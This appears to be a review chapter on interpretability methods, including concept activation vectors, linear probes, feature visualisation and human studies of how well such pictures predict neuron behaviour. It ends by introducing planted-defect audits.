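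In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users define a concept with their own pictures. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label, a user collects striped and random pictures, and a program trains a linear classifier to separate the activations they produce in one layer. The concept activation vector, $v$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

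The next step measures whether moving in that direction makes "zebra" more likely. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, and $h$ computes the zebra logit from it, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

In a layer with two neurons, the gradient of the zebra logit might be (3, 1) and the stripe vector (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so a small move towards stripes raises the logit. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 0.9 means that a small move towards stripes raises the logit in nine out of ten zebra photographs, perhaps by very little.

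A linear classifier produces a vector from any two sets of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of InceptionV1, this check ruled out a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras.

The method can work with very few pictures. Kim and colleagues collected 30 for each concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" label than the other concepts they tried. But they had good reason to try arms, because Mordvintsev and colleagues had seen them in optimised images of dumbbells two years earlier. The test measured an effect that those odd images had suggested, and it is hard to see why anyone would have run it without them.

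Hypotheses are easier to form when experts have a list of what ought to matter. Kim and colleagues used signs that doctors look for to test a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a more serious stage. This was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight. The test found a real fault, but a list of medical signs would not have revealed a reliance on, say, the make of camera.

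### Linear probes

A linear probe omits the question of what influences the output and asks only what someone can read from a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe it as a fill-in-the-blank question about whether a part of the network contains information on some factor. The researcher fills in the blank, freezes the network, and trains a classifier on the activation vector $h$:

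$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change during training, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio mostly used the network's own labels as the factor. In ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the input to 31 per cent after the last block of layers, falling at almost every step.

A probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information from a layer. Later layers do better because they make the information they keep easier to use, even though they discard a lot and cannot add any information about the picture that was missing from the pixels.

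A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, with its weights still random. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the digits passed through the layers. A probe could therefore classify digits more accurately from these layers than from the pixels, although the layers had learned nothing about digits.

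In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov lists the need to define a property beforehand among the method's inherent limitations. Researchers can only probe for properties that they already think are relevant and that somebody has labelled data for. He mentions one attempt to relax this, in which a probe for language models learned its own clusters. Some matched familiar grammatical properties, and others were categories that standard datasets don't usually label. This is a modest step towards exploration, although even these clusters had to be useful for predicting a property the researchers had chosen.

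### The dog-head detector that wasn't there

Tests that begin with a hypothesis can also give false positives. In Olah's example, a researcher expects an ImageNet classifier to contain a dog-head detector, as such classifiers reliably do. She trains a probe on a middle layer, and it predicts very accurately whether a picture contains a dog's head. But this layer has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which the network combines in a later layer.

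The arithmetic is simple. If $s$, $f$ and $e$ are 1 when the layer detects a snout, fur and eyes, and 0 otherwise, the probe can learn

$$p = s + f + e - 2.5$$

which is positive only if all three are present. In ordinary photographs, that nearly always means a dog's head. The researcher's training procedure has built the detector, using parts that the network keeps separate.

The layer does contain information about dogs' heads. Features can be directions as well as neurons, and "snout plus fur plus eyes" is a direction in the layer's activation space. But calling that direction a dog-head detector leads to false predictions. The probe would also respond to a picture with a dog's eyes below its snout, whereas the detector in InceptionV1's later layers depends on the arrangement of the parts. Someone who relied on the label to change how the network handles dogs' heads would also start in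 the wrong layer.

Olah warns more generally that a network contains so much computation that some of it will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis. People who search for evidence of their hypothesis will therefore usually find some, even if they are mistaken. A false confirmation is arguably worse than a missed feature, because the researcher has a high score and no obvious reason to keep looking.

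### Controls and interventions

Researchers have known for years that probes can mislead, and most of the remedies come from work on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

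| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on real tags, but the neural network can learn almost any tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

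The control has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, gets only one random tag, and that a simple lookup table would be the best solution to such a task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends partly on the model, although it was meant to isolate the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

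A control can test a specific alternative explanation for a result. The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish which hidden states, taken from different positions in a language model's reasoning, recover and which fail. A probe could do well by learning that some positions have higher success rates. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 main probes beat these controls.

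None of this would reveal the problem with the dog-head probe. A weighted sum of snout, fur and eyes could not predict random labels for the photographs, so the probe would look highly selective. It has not memorised anything, but it combines real information in a way that the layer does not.

An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe found. If $v$ is the probe's direction, with length 1, a researcher can remove it from every activation vector,

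$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and see whether the network's performance suffers. Belinkov describes two studies of language models that reached opposite conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that tested whether verbs agreed with their subjects. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues removed properties by repeatedly training probes and deleting their directions, and found that a property could be easy to read and yet make little difference when removed. Both could be right, since they tested different models and properties.

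An intervention would identify a property that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. The dog-head probe would probably pass this test too. Deleting the direction "snout plus fur plus eyes" would make the classifier worse at recognising dogs, because later layers need all three. The researcher would have causal evidence but still be wrong about what the layer contains. Testing a scrambled picture of a dog or examining the weights into the next layer would reveal the mistake, but she would have to suspect something before she tried either. Control tasks have the same limitation, because each of these checks rules out a mistake that somebody has already imagined.

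### A gorilla in the data

Having a hypothesis may also make people less observant. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher tested this in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020). They gave students a made-up dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in one day, in separate files for men and women. They asked one group to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether they could conclude anything else, and asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

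Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see that the points formed a picture of a waving gorilla. Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis found it, compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses.

Yanai and Lercher described the first group as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the first group, 64 per cent of students found it, against 26 per cent in the second, a ratio of about two and a half. The sample was also small, at 33 students. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.034, but if one fewer student in the first group had found the gorilla, eight instead of nine, the p-value would have been 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

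It's also unclear how the hypotheses affected the students. They may simply have made the students less likely to plot the data, since all three can be tested with a few lines of code and no graph. If so, the experiment supports Tukey's advice to make graphs at least as much as it supports working without a hypothesis. Similarly, an engineer who runs a concept test on a network and gets a satisfactory score can answer her question without looking at the neurons.

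In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), published in the same journal, Felin and colleagues replied that data are never free of hypotheses, because somebody has to decide what to measure and what is worth noticing. This is fair, and it also applies to open-ended inspection. Someone who looks through feature visualisations has chosen a network, a layer, a strength of prior and a set of photographs, and is more likely to notice what looks familiar. A gorilla is familiar to everyone, but the circuits team had to work out what a high-low frequency detector was. In their response, *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021), Yanai and Lercher described research as alternating between exploring data and testing ideas, and did not ask scientists to give up hypotheses.

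### The case for hypotheses

The strongest argument for starting with a hypothesis is that pictures of neurons are very persuasive whether or not they are right. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, then at Facebook, made this argument in a wider critique of interpretability research that relies too heavily on intuition.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that a striking image makes people feel they understand a network even if it misrepresents what the network does. Researchers can see in it what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn such impressions into specific claims that an experiment could refute.

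One of their examples, which they take from Ferenc Huszár, concerns feature visualisation directly. Imagine a neuron that detects random noise by computing how probable an image would be if every pixel value were drawn from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. Up to a constant, its activation is

$$a(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The optimised image is the maximum at $x = 0$, a plain grey square that looks nothing like the static the neuron detects. Each image has 150,528 numbers, so with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all noise images lie at a distance of about 388 (the square root of 150,528) from that point.

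Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods for making saliency maps produced nearly identical maps after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges informative, so the maps looked sensible even when they had little to do with the network.

The evidence from removing neurons is more awkward for anyone who studies neurons one at a time. Researchers often measure how far a neuron prefers one class with

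$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Neurons with high scores make the most appealing pictures, and it is natural to assume that they matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) by switching neurons off. A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy the network lost without it.

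In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained some networks with a penalty on selectivity and others with a reward for it. The reward made networks less accurate. With the penalty, one network trained on small photographs kept its accuracy while its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and another became over two percentage points more accurate.

This refutes the assumption that the neurons with the clearest preferences contribute most to the network's performance, but it doesn't show that selective neurons have no effect. Zhou and colleagues, in *Revisiting the importance of individual units in CNNs via ablation* (2018), found that removing one neuron barely changed overall accuracy but could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes. When the circuits team deleted a neuron for right-facing dog heads, the effect was similarly narrow. An auditor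 may care more about a narrow effect than about the average, which can hide a rare fault.

### One neuron with three meanings

Dataset examples can mislead as badly as optimised images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. When they used questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. When they used novels, the top examples described people pulling documents, cards and walkie-talkies out of things. On its own, each set of examples would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were different.

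The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

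Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, even if the direction itself has no single meaning.

It's uncertain how far this applies to vision. When Bau and colleagues mixed the neurons of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80 per cent. Single neurons in that network were evidently more interpretable than random mixtures of them. But Network Dissection, the method they used, checks for concepts on a fixed list, while BERT's annotators could report any pattern they saw, so the two results can't be compared directly. Nearly all the dataset examples for InceptionV1 came from ImageNet,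 and checking them against a different collection would be an easy precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a similar precaution with language models by using examples from a varied collection of texts, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

### Observation first, tests afterwards

Leavitt and Morcos include the circuits work among studies that rely on visualisation or qualitative properties. That description is harsh for the work on curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues offered seven separate arguments, but fairer for the work on the many neurons that the team catalogued in minutes.

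Olah and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism. They describe interpretability as a field without an agreed way to judge results. Some researchers want a benchmark that scores methods, and others want experiments with users. Olah and colleagues propose a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers study the network, make claims about it, and try to prove them wrong. A qualitative observation can still lead to such a claim, for instance a prediction of what editing a circuit's weights will do.

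The two positions overlap. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a starting point, and say that an interpretability method need not test a hypothesis if it suggests one that other methods can test. The remaining dispute is over how much to believe before testing. An untested picture is a reason to investigate, and researchers should say so when they publish it. Requiring researchers to have a hypothesis before they look would be a mistake, because it would have ruled out the discovery of the high-low frequency detectors.

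By 2025 the argument had moved to large language models, but the division was still recognisable. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish reverse engineering, which starts with a network's components and tries to identify their roles, from concept-based work, which looks for components that fill proposed roles. They argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in unfamiliar ways. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which a concept test for fins and scales would have missed. Sharkey and colleagues also make validation a required step of reverse engineering, much as Leavitt and Morcos had asked.

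In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a decade of attempts to explain networks from their smallest parts had produced little of practical use, and that systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can grasp. They preferred representation engineering, which starts from high-level properties. Researchers typically compare a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and extract the direction that separates them. This direction is closely related to the concept activation vector. Representation engineering may well be more useful for controlling a model, but researchers still have to think of a concept, such as honesty, before they can look for it.

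Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had worked on ambitious reverse engineering and was disappointed with the progress. They recommended choosing problems that matter for safety, trying simple methods such as probes first, and measuring success on a "proxy task", a concrete test that stands in for the real goal. They still supported exploration, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the researchers had learned anything true.

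That is a sensible discipline, but the results depend heavily on the choice of task. If the task is to detect a named property, a probe will often do better, and exploration will look like a waste of time. A task can measure how well a method finds unanticipated faults only if it includes a fault the inspectors don't know about, so some researchers plant defects in networks and ask colleagues to find them.

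## Experiments and proofs on what feature visualisations tell a viewer

Since 2020, researchers based mainly in Tübingen have used methods from the psychology of perception to test whether a picture of a neuron helps people predict what the neuron will do. Their experiments have involved well over two thousand people. Prediction is easier to measure than whether a picture helps an inspector find a hidden fault. It also matters because someone who can't predict a neuron's behaviour probably hasn't understood it, however clear the picture looks.

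### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one photograph activated a certain channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and the other very weakly. Participants had to pick the strongly activating one, so random guessing would be right half the time. As a guide, they saw nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These were feature visualisations made with the 2017 method in one condition and other ImageNet photographs in the second.

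In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with the synthetic images and 92 per cent with the photographs. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any guiding images they were close to chance, so the synthetic images clearly helped. But the researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

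A rough correction for guessing makes the gap easier to interpret. Suppose a viewer knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and otherwise succeeds at a baseline rate $b$. The score $s$ is then

$$s = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

With $b = 0.5$, the synthetic images settled about 64 per cent of the trials and the photographs 84 per cent.

In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, with scores of 72 per cent for visualisations and 91 per cent for photographs. Across the two experiments, people with experience of neural networks did no better than novices, so lack of training alone doesn't explain the lower scores for synthetic images. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant. With one guiding image instead of eighteen, scores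 fell to about 65 per cent for a visualisation and 73 per cent for a photograph.

### What the photographs' advantage means for discovery

The task favours photographs in one respect, because the guiding and test photographs both come from the extreme ends of the same dataset and so tend to look alike. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. This is a reasonable answer for someone using a classifier on ordinary pictures, but it doesn't help an inspector worried about unusual ones.

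A viewer can score perfectly in the experiment while misunderstanding the neuron, as the two-pixel neuron $a = 2x_1 - x_2$ shows. Both pixels are equally bright in every image in its dataset, so the brighter of two photographs always activates the neuron more. A viewer who has seen only the best dataset example, and wrongly thinks that brightening the second pixel raises the activation, will therefore pick the right photograph in every trial. A viewer who sees the optimised image, with one bright pixel and one dark one, may hesitate because neither photograph resembles it.

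The result supports only the conclusion that dataset examples are better than feature visualisations for predicting a neuron's strongest responses to ordinary photographs, so an inspector who leaves them out loses useful information. The experiment provides little evidence about discovery, because participants never had to say what a channel detects, let alone notice that it detects something odd.

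The result doesn't strongly support feature visualisation either, because Borowski and colleagues had made the task as easy as they could. In tests on two networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made it harder by choosing less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activations. Scores with guiding photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the dataset does, so the synthetic images apparently helped people very little outside the very top of the neuron's range.

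### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation claimed that an optimised image separates the cause of an activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a tennis ball beside a dog. If so, viewers of the image should be able to predict how the activation changes when something covers the ball.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction on InceptionV1. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activates a channel, along with two copies of it, each with a square patch over a different part. The patches were 90 pixels wide and filled with the average colour of the area they covered. The researchers placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel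 more strongly, so chance accuracy was again 50 per cent.

The study involved 323 crowdworkers, and 50 of them contributed to each of five main conditions:

| Guiding images | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Nine feature visualisations | 67 |
| Nine photographs, or nine photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or five photographs with four visualisations | 66 to 67 |

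People scored 60 per cent without any guidance by guessing sensibly. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible would have scored 63 per cent, as would always choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area. With $b = 0.6$ in the correction for guessing, the visualisations determined the answer in only about one trial in six. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only one to six percentage points better, so inattentive crowdworkers don't explain the result.

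This result is more damaging than that of the first experiment. Photographs had an obvious advantage when the task was to match them with other photographs, but here the visualisations should have done better if they isolate causes, and they did only as well as the photographs. Researchers who use feature visualisation usually recommend looking at dataset examples as well, but in this task the mixed condition was no better than either kind of image alone.

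One limit of the experiment is that the patch covers about 16 per cent of the picture. It may hide the dog's snout and the ball together, in which case knowing which of them matters does not help the viewer. Scores also varied greatly between channels. Many stayed near chance, but one channel apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern that was easy to see in both the guiding images and the test photographs. An inspector could learn a lot from a few channels like this one even if the average picture is unhelpful, provided she can tell their pictures from ones that only look clear.

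### Do better networks have clearer features?

All of this would be less worrying if networks became easier to read as they improved. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, attributed the view that they do to Olah in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

According to Hubinger, Olah thought that very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are messier because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. As models get better, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which is more interpretable than the older AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting more interpretable until they reach about human level, after which their concepts would remain clear but become alien to people.

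The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues that made the two-photograph task harder also used the original version to compare nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units (channels or neurons), and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as guidance, people scored around 80 per cent on every network, and no network was easier than InceptionV1. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder.

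With synthetic images, scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. This comparison is less fair than the one with photographs, because earlier researchers had tuned the visualisation method mainly on InceptionV1.

Nine networks are too few to establish a trend, and human participants are expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match people's judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the photographs that activate a unit most and least, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two test photographs. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of a test photograph to a set, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

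$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test photographs.

The scores correlated strongly with the human ones, at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. The researchers also used the program to predict which units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

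They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, although network scores ranged only from roughly 0.80 to 0.91. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, which were nearly impossible to interpret in some networks. A network's average score can hide such units, and a fault could easily involve one of them.

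The researchers also followed one network through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose, which is roughly the opposite of what would happen if confused concepts became clearer with practice. They suspect the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaced them with more complex ones.

### Results on current vision models

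In the most recent study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) first found a problem with the two-photograph task. They replaced the photographs that activate a unit most with ones from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, presumably because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples.

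In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines and concluded that the transformer was the easier of the two. That reversal depends on their method of subtraction, because the correction for guessing used above gives 57 or 58 per cent for ResNet-50 and 57 per cent for the transformer, which is nearly a tie. Under either method, differences of a few points between networks in the older studies deserve little weight.

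Colin and colleagues designed a task that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. Participants saw a MACO visualisation of a feature from a sparse autoencoder, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heat map for each photograph. They then clicked where they thought the feature was active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means that the feature was no more active at that place than on average across the photograph, and 100 means that they clicked where it was most active. Other participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

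The study included 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two transformers had learned from labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks.

| Network | Training | Location score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 3.41 |
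| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised network of similar size. Different people's written descriptions of these models' features also agreed less than their descriptions of ViT-B's. People were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so judging a picture by how clear it feels can be misleading.

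Features that occupy a compact area of the image were easier to understand, and networks with more such features scored higher, with a correlation of 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among individual units in 2023 but found no reliable one. Both the new correlation and the finding that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated are based on only six networks. The supervised networks may also have had an advantage, because Colin and colleagues chose features by their contribution to predicting ImageNet labels.

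Olah's conjecture has done badly overall, at least as a claim about single units in image classifiers. A supporter could say that the clear concepts are still there but spread over several neurons. The 2026 results weaken that reply, because sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover such features. A supporter could also say that these networks are already past human level, so their concepts have started to become alien. Colin and colleagues suggest something similar when they speculate about "superhuman" features. But InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and on this account clarity would have to peak at about that point. Unless somebody defines in advance what counts as human level, almost any result could fit the conjecture.

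### Whether synthetic images take the same path

A viewer can predict a neuron's response without learning how the network produces it, so Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the network's behaviour directly in *Don't trust your eyes*. If an optimised picture of a cat explains how InceptionV1 recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

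They used neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. At every earlier layer, they measured how similarly two images activate the units, using a rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from weakest to strongest. They then placed the result on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. For example, values of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30 give a score of 0.25. A score of 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs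 of other classes are.

The score was about 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level details, but the difference also appeared in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

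The result is serious, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Photographs of the same class also share backgrounds and photographic style, which an optimised image leaves out by design, and this lowers its score. A real photograph of a cat would score 1 automatically. The check therefore gives higher scores to methods that stay close to the dataset, such as VITAL. An inspector who wants to see responses that the dataset never triggers might have to accept a lower score. Even so, the low scores mean that a picture of a class can't replace the chain of features that leads to the class. Researchers would have to trace that chain separately, as the circuits team did for dogs' heads.

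Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

### What a maximum can't determine

The same paper contains a theorem about whether any improved version of the method could be reliable. It treats a neuron as a function $f$ that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation. The viewer receives the images that activate the neuron most and least, along with their activations, and must predict $f(x)$ for other images $x$.

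One strategy always works to some extent. If the viewer guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations every time, the error can never exceed half the distance between them. The theorem states that no strategy is guaranteed to do better. For any method of prediction, and any neuron $f$, there is another neuron $f'$ with the same two images and the same two activations for which the prediction $\hat f$ fails badly on some image:

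$$\max_x |f'(x) - \hat f(x)| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The two-pixel neuron makes this concrete. Shifted and rescaled so that its activations run from 0 to 1, it belongs to the family

$$f_u(x) = u\,x_1 + (1-u)(1-x_2)$$

with $u = \tfrac{2}{3}$. For every $u$ between 0 and 1, the best image is (1, 0), with an activation of 1, and the worst is (0, 1), with an activation of 0. But when both pixels are white, the activation is $u$, which could be almost anything. The pictures reveal that the first pixel helps and the second hurts, and nothing about which of them matters more.

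In the earlier version of this example, the program kept the image at a fixed length, so the best image was proportional to the weights. A viewer who knew that the neuron was a simple weighted sum could have worked out the whole function from that image. For such simple neurons, whether a viewer can do this therefore depends on how the program limits the image. Real neurons deep in a network are not simple weighted sums, so a different limit wouldn't let a viewer work out their functions this way.

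Geirhos and colleagues prove versions of the result for neural networks in general, networks trained in the usual way, piecewise linear functions (the kind that ReLU networks compute) and functions that only increase. For all of these, the viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are very restrictive, such as linear functions of a single number. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation changes as the image changes also helps, but only if the limit is tight.

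The theorem assumes a viewer who has one advantage over a real one and several disadvantages. The viewer gets the true maximum and minimum, which no program is guaranteed to find, but sees no dataset examples, no variety of optimised images and none of the weights. The viewer must also predict responses to every possible image, including meaningless static, and fails after a single bad prediction. The theorem rules out a guarantee, which an auditor has more reason to care about than most people do, but it does not rule out ordinary usefulness. In practice, people who looked at visualisations predicted responses to photographs better than chance.

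### The defenders' reply

Supporters of feature visualisation can answer that they never meant it to work alone. *Feature Visualization* already warned that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. The case for curve detectors used optimised images as one of seven arguments, alongside dataset examples, drawn curves and the weights. On this view, researchers use visualisations to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore, not to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including dataset samples.

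This answers the theorem well, because the theorem applies to a viewer who has only the two extreme images, while the weights determine a neuron's response to every image, even if people find them hard to read. It also answers the first experiment, where photographs had the advantage, because a method for suggesting ideas doesn't have to predict responses to other photographs better than dataset examples do. It only partly answers the finding about paths through the network, because a strange image can suggest a true hypothesis about what activates a neuron but is a poor guide to the steps in between.

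The reply is weaker against the experiment with covered photographs, where people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one kind. Nobody in that experiment had access to the weights, so it doesn't show whether a full circuit analysis would have helped. The reply also doesn't remove the danger of deliberate manipulation, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that people can manipulate dataset examples too. Testing a hypothesis is a safeguard only if somebody does it, which is less likely when a picture inspires as much misplaced confidence as DINOv2's features did.

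If the purpose of a visualisation is to suggest hypotheses, researchers could measure how good those hypotheses are. They could show one group photographs and another group the same photographs with visualisations, ask both to write down what each neuron detects, and test every description on new and edited images. Colin and colleagues came closest to this when they collected written descriptions, but they showed all their participants the visualisation, the photographs and the heat maps together, so we can't tell from the results what the visualisation added.

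## Planted defects: can inspectors find a flaw they were not told about?

Experimenters who plant a fault in a network know what an inspector should find. They can hand the network over without saying what they changed and count how often the inspector identifies the fault. Nobody can do this count for an ordinary network, because its faults are unknown.

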